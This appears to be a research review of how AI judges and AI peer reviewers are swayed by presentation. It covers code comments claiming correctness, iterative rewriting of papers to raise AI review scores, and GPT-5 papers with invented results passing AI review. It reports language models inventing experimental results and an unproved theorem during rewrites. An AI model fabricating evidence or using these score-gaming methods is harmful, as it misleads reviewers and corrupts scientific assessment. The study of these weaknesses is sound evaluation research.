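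Warning the models about misleading reasoning improved accuracy on chemistry questions by 6 to 10%. On the preference dataset where the models were most easily misled, warnings and requests to reflect mostly failed, and some reasoning models' accuracy fell by up to 8%. Other researchers have found judges that passed answers with no content.

### Comments and names in computer code

Code allows a cleaner test, because a programmer can change how a program looks without changing what it does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect programs in five programming languages. They changed comments and variable names, which have no effect on the result, or added functions that the program never used. Six LLM judges then decided whether each program was correct. These are GPT-4o's results for programs in Python:

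| Change | Correct programs it accepted | Incorrect programs it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment claiming that the code is correct | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Meaningless variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| Comment claiming that an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 67.2% |
| Comment admitting inexperience | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 82.5% |

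A change that makes a judge more lenient raises the first figure and lowers the second. Simply claiming that the code was correct had this effect on every judge, most of all on the two open Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 49.0% of the correct Python programs without the claim and 83.3% with it. Claiming that an expert wrote the code had little effect, so the judges were not simply deferring to authority.

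Comments that described the wrong task changed GPT-4o's scores the most, lowering them. This shows how heavily a judge can rely on an author's description of a program instead of working out what the code does, although such comments are not a formal trapping. A human reviewer would be right to complain about the comments, but not to conclude that the program fails.

Replacing clear variable names with long strings of random letters is the closest parallel to needless jargon. It makes a program harder for people to read, yet it made the judges more lenient in 80% of comparisons, by a few percentage points on average. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect. When Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions to each Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the incorrect programs, up from 37%. The additions also made the programs more than five times as long, so the judge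 may have been responding to length as much as to apparent complexity.

All six judges are now old models, and they did poorly even on unaltered programs. GPT-4o, for example, accepted more than a third of the incorrect Python programs in their original form. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to devise test cases before judging roughly halved the effect of the changes on incorrect programs, but its overall accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. It had to work out each program's output by reasoning, which is less reliable than running the program.

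### What a judge is able to check

LLM judges do much better when they have something definite to compare. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests AI models on research mathematics. An LLM judge that only had to compare a final answer with a known one agreed with the correct verdict 99.65% of the time. MathArena doesn't use LLM judges for complete proofs because they may be biased. Instead, models must write these proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so impressive notation cannot raise the score.

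This helps explain why the effects of appearance vary so much. Fake reasoning harmed judgments of preference more than judgments of fact, and dense notation was associated with higher marks from lenient judges but not from GPT-5.2 Pro. Greater ability does not fully protect a judge, though. In Moon and colleagues' tests, comments about the wrong task misled GPT-4o more easily than the smaller GPT-4o mini, perhaps because GPT-4o paid closer attention to their content.

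Directly claiming that the work is correct made judges more lenient far more reliably than adding complexity did, and formulas in real papers brought no visible advantage over human scores. An author trying to exploit an AI reviewer would therefore have little reason to start by adding equations. Stating that a theorem settles the question might be more effective, especially if the reviewer cannot follow the proof.

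## Whether rewriting alone raises a real paper's score

Most of the experiments so far changed one feature of a text at a time. But an author who wants a better score can have a language model revise the whole paper, then keep whichever version an AI reviewer scores highest. Several studies from 2026 measured the score gain from this kind of rewriting, aiming to change only a paper's presentation and keep its methods, data, equations and results fixed.

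Two things can distort the result. First, an AI reviewer's scores vary somewhat between readings, so a paper with an unluckily low first score will probably score higher the second time even if it is unchanged. A study that selects papers for their low AI scores will therefore find a gain from almost any rewrite, even a useless one. Second, a language model told to improve a paper may strengthen its claims or add material, and the score may then change because of the new content rather than the wording.

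### A single rewrite

Baumann and colleagues did the least to tailor papers to the AI reviewers. They had GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions, each in a single pass in response to an AI review. Across 24 combinations of rewriting model, instructions and AI reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Lucky and unlucky first scores should roughly cancel out in a random sample, so they are unlikely to explain the gain. The two GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. GPT models did all the rewriting, so this may partly reflect a preference for prose from their own model family.

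The rewrites increased both hedging and emphasis. In the average paper, they added about 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. They also added about 34 words of emphasis and removed 23. In earlier experiments, AI reviewers lowered their scores when hedges weakened a paper's key claims. Hedges elsewhere in a paper may lower scores less, or other changes in the rewrites may have outweighed them.

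However, the rewriting sometimes changed the content. Baumann and colleagues compared the original and rewritten versions of five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but one rewrite invented results for an extra experiment, and another added a theorem that the original had not proved. Some of the 0.45-point gain may therefore have come from what looked like new substance.

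The same study checked how well real review scores predicted which papers ICLR 2026 accepted, using Pangram's labels to separate AI-written reviews from the rest. Among 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time. For AI scores, the figure was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

This comparison favours the human reviewers somewhat. Papers received about four reviews each, mostly from people, so the human average usually combined more scores and was less noisy. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 5. The smaller gap is still more than chance would explain, but it measures agreement with the conference's decisions rather than with research quality, and the people who made those decisions had seen the scores.

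### Changing only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract of each paper, which makes it much easier to be sure that the evidence stayed the same. Their main sample was 80 rejected conference submissions, half written by people and half written by AI systems for Agents4Science, a conference that accepts AI-generated papers. The abstract made up about 3.5% of the text.

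The researchers tried three kinds of abstract: a paraphrase with the same meaning, a new abstract that was faithful to the paper, and an exaggerated one. For each kind, they searched for a version that an AI reviewer scored highly. They then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the new version, and counted a success only if the increase in scores was statistically significant.

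With the best of the three abstracts, about 38% of papers met this standard. The average gain among those papers was 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages leave out every paper for which the rewriting failed. If the other 62% did not change on average, the gain across all papers would be roughly

0.38 × 1.31 ≈ 0.50 points with Gemini 3 Flash
0.38 × 0.88 ≈ 0.33 points with GPT 5.4 Mini

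Some of the successes must also be luck. If three abstracts per paper had no effect on the score, and each were tested independently with a 5% false positive rate, about 14% of papers would still show at least one success. The observed 38% is well above that, so luck can't explain all the successes.

Rewriting succeeded for over 50% of the papers that the AI reviewer had originally rejected, but for under 30% of borderline papers. Unlucky first scores may explain part of this difference, although luck affects an average of eight reviews much less than it affects a single review.

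With both AI reviewers, the fresh but faithful abstracts succeeded more often than the exaggerated ones. This fits the mixed evidence on bold wording, where overclaiming did not reliably help.

The AI reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution rose more than their scores for presentation. This is hard to justify, because a new abstract cannot make an experiment sounder. The new abstracts were also no more fluent, as measured by how predictable their wording was to a language model. A fluent abstract is not always clear, but this result makes it less likely that the reviewers were simply rewarding smoother prose.

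L. Li and colleagues also tested new abstracts on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*. With Gemini 3 Flash, four papers' scores rose significantly, by an average of 0.66 points. With GPT 5.4 Mini, only one score did, which is the number expected by chance from 20 tests with a 5% error rate. These papers were about twice as long as the conference submissions, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the model read.

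### Repeated revision of the whole paper

Yang and colleagues tried hardest to raise scores through rewriting. They collected more than 500 unpublished papers on machine learning and related fields and had a language model revise each one over several rounds in response to AI reviews. They kept a new version only if the reviews improved. The model could rewrite the introduction, the discussion and the account of earlier work, and could rephrase the description of the method, but it was not allowed to change data, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results.

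| AI reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Gain | Papers that gained at least a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |

The average gain was 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Noise cannot explain gains this large, because the standard deviation across repeated reviews of the same paper was below 0.3 points for all three models.

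The rating scale makes some of the gains look bigger than they are. The only possible ratings were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so moving up one step from 3 (a rejection) to 5 (just below the acceptance threshold) counts as a gain of two points. After all the revision, the average score from both Claude models was still below 6, the lowest rating that favours acceptance.

In a comparison on a smaller set of papers, repeated revision raised scores more than a single rewrite did. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, a single rewrite in the style of Baumann and colleagues raised scores by 0.33 points, repeated revision without any attempt to exploit the AI reviewer raised them by 0.90, and the full system raised them by 1.53. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gains were 0.25, 0.55 and 1.02. An author could therefore get more than half of the full gain just by revising repeatedly in response to AI reviews.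 This strengthens the worry that authors would use King and Worthington's official review prompt to raise their scores.

An author may not know which model a reviewer will use. Yang and colleagues took some of the papers they had revised for one model and had another model review them. The average gain was 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 when the reviewing model was the one the papers were revised for. In the weakest pairing, the gain was 0.13. An author who guesses the wrong model can still expect to benefit, but much less reliably.

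### How little the trappings contributed

In the study by Yang and colleagues, changing how a paper described its contribution worked better than adding formal features. Rounds that repositioned a paper in relation to earlier work led to an improved version 49.3% of the time, compared with 26.5% for rounds that added an algorithm box, which sets out a procedure as formatted steps. The average for all rounds was 30.8%, so the boxes seem to have contributed little. However, these rates do not isolate the effect of any one change, because each round could combine several changes and the system chose them to suit the latest criticism.

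Kousha and Thelwall describe an experiment on novelty claims that was part of a more controlled study, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The study changed six features of the same 120 papers one at a time, each in two opposite directions. The table shows the average change from the original score, on a ten-point scale.

| Feature | Version with more of it | Version with less of it | Difference |
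|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on comparisons and patterns in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertive claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Broad framing of the paper's scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominent statement of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formal technical wording | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complex vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Formal technical wording raised scores by about a tenth of a point compared with plain wording, and complex vocabulary had almost no effect. This is the most direct test of formal trappings in full papers, and it agrees with the weak effects of difficult wording in earlier studies. The AI reviewers responded instead to how the paper described the value of its own results.

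The last column is more reliable than the two before it because it compares the two rewrites with each other. Low original scores tended to rise even when the rewriting played down the paper's strengths, and high ones tended to fall, as you would expect if the original scores were partly luck. Comparing the rewrites with each other removes this problem because both start from the same original.

The effects of the six features did not add up when their favourable versions were combined. The combined rewrites raised scores by 0.38 points on average when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. A stricter review prompt, which told the AI reviewers not to reward presentation, lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to the rewriting.

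Yang and colleagues also found that revision strengthened praise more often than it softened criticism. They used a separate language model to compare the reviews before and after each round of revision. The praise became stronger in 86.1% of rounds, while the criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. In 15.8% of the rounds that raised a paper's score, the criticism became harsher.

For papers with concrete gaps, such as tests on only one dataset, gains from rewriting levelled off at a score of about 5.0 to 5.5. This suggests a limit to what trappings can do. They can make a paper look more impressive, but an AI reviewer can keep pointing out that an experiment is missing.

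One paper in the study was an exception to this limit. It had tested its method on only two datasets, but its score rose from 3 to 6. The original review had criticized the paper's theory as not rigorously established. The revision restated a known mathematical bound as a formal proposition, with no new mathematics, and the criticism softened to a lack of deeper analysis. Many other parts of the paper changed at the same time, so the proposition's share of the gain is unknown. This formal trapping may still have helped, perhaps because it seemed to answer a specific criticism, which an unrequested algorithm box would not do.

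### Whether clearer writing deserves the credit

One objection to all these studies is that clearer papers should get higher scores. Explaining a contribution well is part of a scientist's job, and readers can check and use a well-written paper more easily. If a language model helps authors write such papers, an AI reviewer that gives them higher scores is working as it should.

Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable, but reply that their rewriting was fully automatic, added no real experiments and aimed at an AI reviewer's preferences instead of better science. They also argue that such rewriting would harm science even if it made each paper clearer, because papers would become more alike. In their sample, the average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose by 6.5% after rewriting. This is a reasonable worry about the whole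 system, but greater similarity does not show that any particular paper received too high a score.

Yang and colleagues argue in their reply that the AI reviewers confused better presentation with better science. In the paper with two datasets, the original review said two were too few for a leading conference. The revision described the same datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the new review repeated that phrase as a strength, although it still mentioned the narrow range of the experiments. Clarity cannot explain the change, because the new wording added no information about the datasets.

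Other changes to the same paper are easier to defend. The first review also listed the lack of any analysis of computational requirements as a weakness. The revision added this analysis, and the criticism disappeared. Yang and colleagues count this as a weakness that disappeared without any change in scientific content, but adding a missing analysis is a normal way to respond to a reviewer.

Their own check with human readers also leaves some doubt about whether the content stayed the same. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which, and judged the scientific content to be the same in 20 pairs. Methods and experimental set-ups scored close to the maximum of 2 for similarity, but the main claims scored only 0.97. So a third of the revisions changed more than the style, mostly in the main claims. This weakens the study, but it also weakens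 the objection, because a paper that claims more from the same evidence has not simply become clearer.

*LLM-REVal* gives a rough idea of how much criticism a text revision can legitimately answer. Its researchers examined 22 papers that a language model had revised in response to AI reviews, and listed the complaints that no longer appeared afterwards. They set aside 56 that no change of wording could fix, such as requests for new comparisons. The revisions had really dealt with 81 of the other 174. Counting all 230,

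81 / 230 ≈ 35%

Of the complaints that disappeared, about a third did so for a good reason, but the problems behind the rest were still there. Some of the rest may have disappeared by chance, because two AI reviews of the same paper do not always raise the same points.

The objection is therefore partly right, and some of each gain is probably deserved. But it does not explain why soundness scores rose when only the abstract had changed. To measure the undeserved part, researchers would need human experts to score both versions without knowing which was the rewrite. Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues did this. If the experts also scored the rewritten papers higher, the reason could be that the rewrites were clearer or that the same framing influences people too.

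### Papers that an AI wrote

If AI reviewers favour a certain style of presentation, papers by language models might have an advantage from the start. *LLM-REVal* tested this with 100 human-written ICLR submissions and 100 AI-written papers on matching topics. The AI-written papers reported results that a model had predicted rather than experimental results. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers capped each predicted improvement at the improvement reported in the matching human paper.

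All three AI reviewers gave the AI-written papers higher average scores than the human papers, by 0.33 points with GPT-5.5, 0.17 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.14 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a language model polished 40% of the text of the human papers, their average score also rose, from 5.69 to 5.94.

Human judges leaned the other way. Two people with graduate training in computer science judged each of the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead, about 0.8 points on average. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments (56.7%) and the AI-written paper in 10 (33.3%), with three ties. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time.

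Picking the pairs with the largest leads also tends to select the AI reviewer's biggest mistakes, so people might have agreed with it more often on the other 85 pairs. The sample casts doubt on the AI reviewers' strongest preferences, but it doesn't show that people generally prefer the human papers.

Data from real conferences make it look less likely that language models have a particular bias towards AI-written text. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, using word frequencies to detect help from a language model. At ICLR, reviews written with such help gave scores 0.25 points higher than other reviews when the paper showed little sign of AI writing. The gap was 0.63 points when the paper had also been written with AI help, which at first looks like favouritism.

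When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the extra generosity towards AI-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to about 0.10, which was not statistically significant. Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that weak papers are more likely to have had AI help.

Leniency alone cannot explain the results of *LLM-REVal*, though, because a lenient reviewer narrows the gap between a weak paper and a better one but does not put the weak paper ahead. Either the AI-written papers in that experiment were better than the small human check suggests, or the AI reviewers gave them credit for something besides quality. The two studies also differ in who did the reviewing. The reviewers in the conference data were people who had used a language model to some extent, and they may have corrected its scores.

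The abstract experiment is a further hint that style plays some part. When L. Li and colleagues had a language model paraphrase abstracts or rewrite them from scratch, human-written papers gained significantly more often than AI-written ones. The AI-written papers may have had less to gain because their abstracts were already in a style the AI reviewers favoured.

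## Whether AI reviewers notice that the substance is missing

The rewriting experiments changed a paper's presentation but kept its evidence. *BadScientist* tested the more extreme case of papers that looked professional but had no evidence behind them.

### Papers with invented results

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 write papers on 25 topics in AI without running any experiments. It invented data, made figures from them and wrote a conventional paper around the figures. Each paper used one of five ways to look convincing, or all five together. GPT-5 wrote four papers per topic for each of these six set-ups, or about 100 papers per set-up. It had no information about the reviewers and never revised a paper in response to their comments.

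Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored every paper, and a paper passed if its average score reached a pass mark. The researchers set two pass marks by running the same models on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. At the stricter mark, 7, the models would accept roughly the same share of real papers as the conference did, 31.7%. The looser mark, 6.667, is the lowest score for which the conference had accepted an estimated half or more of the papers that reached it.

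The two marks differ by only one point from one reviewer. Each is the average of three whole-number scores, so a 7 requires a total of 21 points and a 6.667 requires 20.

| Set-up | Passed at 7 | Passed at 6.667 |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| Statistical display | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% |
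| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% |

The study's headline figure, 82.0%, uses the looser mark of 6.667. The study does not report how many real papers passed at that mark, so only the figures at the stricter mark can be compared with the conference's 31.7%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) also points out that the 82% comes from AI reviews, and that no conference accepted these papers.

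The headline set-up changes the claimed result, so it is not really a formal trapping either. A reviewer who takes the numbers on trust should give a higher score to a paper that reports a huge improvement. Statistical display, which included precise significance values, error bars and tidy tables, is a much better example of a trapping. Papers with it passed 53.5% of the time, well above the real rate.

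The proof with a hidden gap did little better than real papers, at 35.4%. That difference is too small to interpret. With 200 real papers, the researchers' own error bound allows the acceptance rate at any pass mark to be off by up to

√(ln 80 / 400) ≈ 0.105

or about 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence. But even a pass rate equal to that of real papers is a poor result for the reviewers, since these papers reported experiments that never took place.

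The study did not include invented papers written without any of the five strategies, so its results cannot show how much each strategy adds. If such papers also passed about half the time, statistical display would have contributed almost nothing. The closest substitute is the group of papers whose only strategy was polished presentation, which passed 44.0% of the time. Papers with statistical display alone did 9.5 percentage points better, but with about 100 papers in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Papers that used all five strategies passed no more often than those with statistical display alone.

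### Warnings that did not lower the score

GPT-5 read the reviewers' comments and recorded whether each review raised a concern about the paper's integrity. At least one of the three reviewers raised such a concern for between 31% and 52% of papers, depending on the set-up. Nearly all these warnings came from o3; the other two models raised concerns about fewer than 9% of papers in every set-up.

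The AI reviewers still passed many of the papers whose integrity they questioned. Among papers with statistical display, o3 gave a passing score to 52.0% of those it questioned, compared with 26% to 41% in the other set-ups. In three set-ups, o4-mini passed every paper it questioned, but it raised so few concerns that its percentages are each based on only a handful of papers.

A reviewer might raise a mild concern, such as asking to see the code, and still believe the results and pass the paper. GPT-5's yes-or-no label does not separate that request from a suspicion of fraud. Still, other AI graders similarly note problems that their final verdicts or reviews don't reflect. In QEDBench, LLM judges described a serious flaw in a proof and then passed the proof. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that keeps a log while it reads, and found that some errors in the log never reached the final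 review.

One possible remedy is to ask AI reviewers for an integrity check. Jiang and colleagues gave reviewers 50 real papers and 50 invented ones and told them to write the usual review, label each paper as either supported or at risk of fabrication, and quote evidence for the label.

| | Ordinary review | With integrity check |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one warning | 57.3% | 86.0% |
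| Papers that passed at 7 | 28.0% | 44.0% |
| Papers that passed at 6.667 | 37.0% | 58.0% |

Both warnings and acceptances rose. The study does not report these figures separately for real and invented papers, so the additional passes could all have gone to real papers, which would be an improvement. But if 86% of papers received a warning and 44% passed, at least 30% passed despite a warning, so the warnings had little influence on the scores.

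If a conference had rejected every paper that o3, with the integrity check, labelled as risky, it would have stopped 81.6% of the invented papers but also 44.9% of the real ones. The other two reviewers flagged no invented papers, so rejecting papers based on their labels would not have stopped any of them.

### Averaging several reviewers

Using more reviewers is the traditional protection against one reviewer's mistake. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound that shows how much it can help. Suppose *M* independent reviewers score a paper on a scale of width *R*, and each score has variance σ². Let γ be the distance between the paper's expected score and the pass mark. Then

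P(wrong decision) ≤ exp(−*M*γ² / (2σ² + ⅔*R*γ))

On a scale from 1 to 10, with σ and γ both equal to 1, the right-hand side is exp(−*M*/8). Three reviewers reduce the bound only to 69%, but 30 reviewers reduce it to 2.4%. (These are upper limits, and the error rates in the researchers' simulations were well below them.)

In this formula, however, a wrong decision is one that differs from the decision the same reviewers would reach if they scored the paper endlessly and averaged the results. The paper's actual soundness appears nowhere. A score can be written as

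score = quality + shared bias + random error

Averaging *M* scores divides the variance of the random error by *M* but does not change the bias, so adding reviewers can make a wrong decision more likely. Suppose a paper deserves a 6, the pass mark is 7, and the paper's statistical display adds two points to every reviewer's score. Its expected score is then 8, and according to the bound, a panel of 30 will accept it at least 97.6% of the time.

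Calibrating the pass mark on real submissions removes a shared bias that raises every paper's score equally. If the reviewers added two points to every paper, the pass mark would rise by two points as well. Calibration doesn't remove a bonus that goes mainly to papers with formal trappings, because an honest paper without them has to meet the higher pass mark without the bonus.

The bound also assumes that the reviewers' random errors are independent. If any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

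σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / *M*)

which never falls below ρσ², however many reviewers there are. With a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers reduce the variance by a third instead of two thirds. Independence is a generous assumption for three models from one developer.

Reviews at real conferences seem to be getting less independent too. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, found that the overlap between criticisms of the same ICLR paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Pairs in which a detector flagged both reviews as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than pairs in which it flagged neither, so AI use may explain part of the rise, but probably less than half. Overlapping criticisms can also be correct, so this is only indirect evidence of a shared bias.

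Pooling criticisms works better than averaging scores, provided the reviewers differ. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had the papers reviewed by several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and by two commercial review tools. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors. The best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the general models together caught 91, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. An editor who reads all the comments needs only one reviewer to catch a flaw, but in an average score that reviewer's low mark can be offset by two others who missed it.

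### Harsh reviewers that miss flaws

Many AI reviewers score papers higher than people do, but those tested in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) tended to be harsh. Four current models, two of them open, reviewed 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript. The models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws.

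Hamroun treats the harsh recommendations as false alarms because the articles had already passed editorial review. This is only partly fair, since good journals publish flawed papers and a demanding reviewer could reasonably want more work on an accepted article. The disagreement between the models is harder to excuse. On the same 200 articles, one model recommended major revision or rejection 17.5% of the time and another did so every time, which cannot help an editor choose between articles.

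*Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* found a similar spread on a narrower task. Three models checked published clinical trials against CONSORT, a standard list of what a trial report should include, and gave average compliance scores of 80.8%, 64.4% and 54.7%. A review's strictness evidently depends a great deal on which model writes it.

Qin and colleagues' prompts had suggested that a stricter reviewer is not necessarily a better judge, and Jiang and colleagues' second remedy is another example. They dropped the review and asked each model only whether a paper contained fabricated or unsupported material.

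| Model | Invented papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57.0% |
| o4-mini | 64.0% | 74.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.0% | 12.0% | 56.0% |

o3 was suspicious of almost everything and GPT-4.1 of very little, yet they were about equally accurate, and neither was much better than a coin toss. Making GPT-4.1 stricter might have turned it into something like o3, with many more warnings and no better judgement.

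Leniency therefore doesn't fully explain the failures of AI reviewers. An editor could correct leniency by raising the pass mark, but a reviewer that is harsh to everyone and still misses planted flaws needs better evidence or better reasoning. Formal trappings could still help an author with such a reviewer, although Hamroun's experiment did not test this. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers a hint that they could, since giving models a paper's figures as well as its text slightly raised the scores they gave and reduced the number of errors they detected.

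AI verdicts on ordinary papers contain useful information. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers from two finance meetings in 2024 and followed the papers for two years. Those that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the field's top three journals, after allowing for the authors' reputations. GPT-4o's judgements of correctness and exposition helped predict publication, but its judgements of originality and significance did not. GPT-5 showed the same pattern. Publication is an imperfect measure of soundness, though, and journal editors may also reward polished exposition.

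### Newer models and planted errors

Detection has improved quickly. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a report for the Russian science site N + 1, describes a test led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, in which 15 models reviewed clinical trial papers containing 14 types of methodological error. Some papers came from an earlier study of 607 human reviewers, and others were trials from 2026 that the models were less likely to have memorised. The models' average detection rates ranged from 53% to 99%, compared with about 27% for people. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 94%.

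Two other Claude models judged whether each review had found the errors, so both judges came from the same developer as Opus 5.5. They worked from a fixed answer key, which left limited room for favouritism. Heng Li raises a larger doubt about what the test measures, accepting that AI is good at spotting errors but arguing that the test has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences.

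The low human figure is consistent with older research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. In another, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Human reviewers evidently cannot be relied on to notice when a paper's substance is missing.

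Jiang and colleagues tested three models from 2025, and the newest models' results suggest that those figures may no longer apply. But a model that scores well on one kind of error may do poorly on another. *ProReviewer* used 115 papers, each with a single error that altered a finding, a result or a conclusion. Its best system, built on a small open model, listed the error among the paper's weaknesses only 27% of the time. A system based on a model about 50 times as large did so 21% of the time.

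### Reviewers that can run code and read the literature

A reviewer with tools can check a claim instead of judging how convincing it sounds. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They compared twelve systems, including their own, called Skepthical, which runs code, checks algebra by computer and must retrieve the papers that an author cites. These are some of the detection rates in astrophysics:

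| AI reviewer | Citation errors | Numerical errors | Mathematical errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 36.7% |
| The same with tools | 8.9% | 42.2% | 19.0% | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| The same with tools | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 61.3% |
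| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 70.6% |

Tools helped only when the instructions led the model to use them. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude could have run code but only read each paper and replied. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts across the astrophysics papers, and it detected mathematical and numerical errors significantly better than the same model without tools. It could also have looked up cited papers but never did. Skepthical had to look them up, which probably explains its large lead on citation errors.

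That lead disappeared in machine learning, where Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors and Claude with tools found 60.0%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models' existing knowledge of that literature lets them recognise many false attributions. Skepthical's overall advantage is also fragile, since GPT-5.5 with a shorter version of the detailed prompt and no tools found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, which is not statistically different from Skepthical's 70.6%.

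Literature searches could also help reviewers check claims of novelty, which raised scores in some of the rewriting experiments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a tool that compared new claims with earlier work. It found every exact copy of a planted claim, nearly all paraphrases and about three-quarters of the results scattered across several papers. It raised no false alarms.

Even capable AI reviewers still struggle with mathematics. On papers without planted errors, 30% of the leading systems' complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their complaints about general issues. These false alarms might partly explain why Qin and colleagues' AI reviewers rated formula-heavy papers lower relative to people's ratings.

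### Evidence that never reaches the page

All these tests plant something that a careful reader could find in the manuscript. Omissions are harder to spot, and all seven of Litvak's undetected errors were omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted a paper's disclosures about preregistration and its statement that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. No system's comments addressed whether the authors had left out any results. The systems that caught more errors also tended to write more comments (GPT-5.5 made 512 on the ten papers), and Litvak did not check how many of the comments unrelated to the planted errors were correct.

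Competently invented data may be even harder to detect. If the numbers agree with one another and the conclusions follow from them, neither a better prompt nor a recalculation will reveal that nobody ran the experiment. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a study of hidden methodological failures in AI-run research in which auditors who saw only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' detectors, which also had only the manuscript, were about as accurate. When the auditors had records of the work itself, their accuracy rose to 81.5%.

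## What graders, journals and conferences can do about it

Checking the work itself is the surest protection against formal trappings, but it takes time and expertise. Easier remedies adjust the grader's scores or instructions without examining the evidence.

### Adjusting scores for style

A developer who suspects that a grader favours some feature can estimate the bonus and subtract it. The usual method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

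P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB + β(xA − xB))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). In a ranking of chatbots, θA and θB are the strengths of chatbots A and B, xA and xB measure the feature in their answers, and β is the bonus for each unit of the feature. A computer finds the values that best fit thousands of recorded comparisons. Chatbot Arena introduced rankings adjusted in this way for length and formatting in 2024.

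Suppose chatbot A uses six technical terms per 100 words, chatbot B uses two, and A wins 60% of their comparisons. Without the adjustment, A leads by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 points. If each extra term is worth 0.15 points, jargon contributes 0.15 × (6 − 2) = 0.60 points, more than the whole lead:

θA − θB ≈ 0.41 − 0.60 = −0.19

If both chatbots used equally technical language, A would win only about 45% of the time, and B would move ahead in the ranking.

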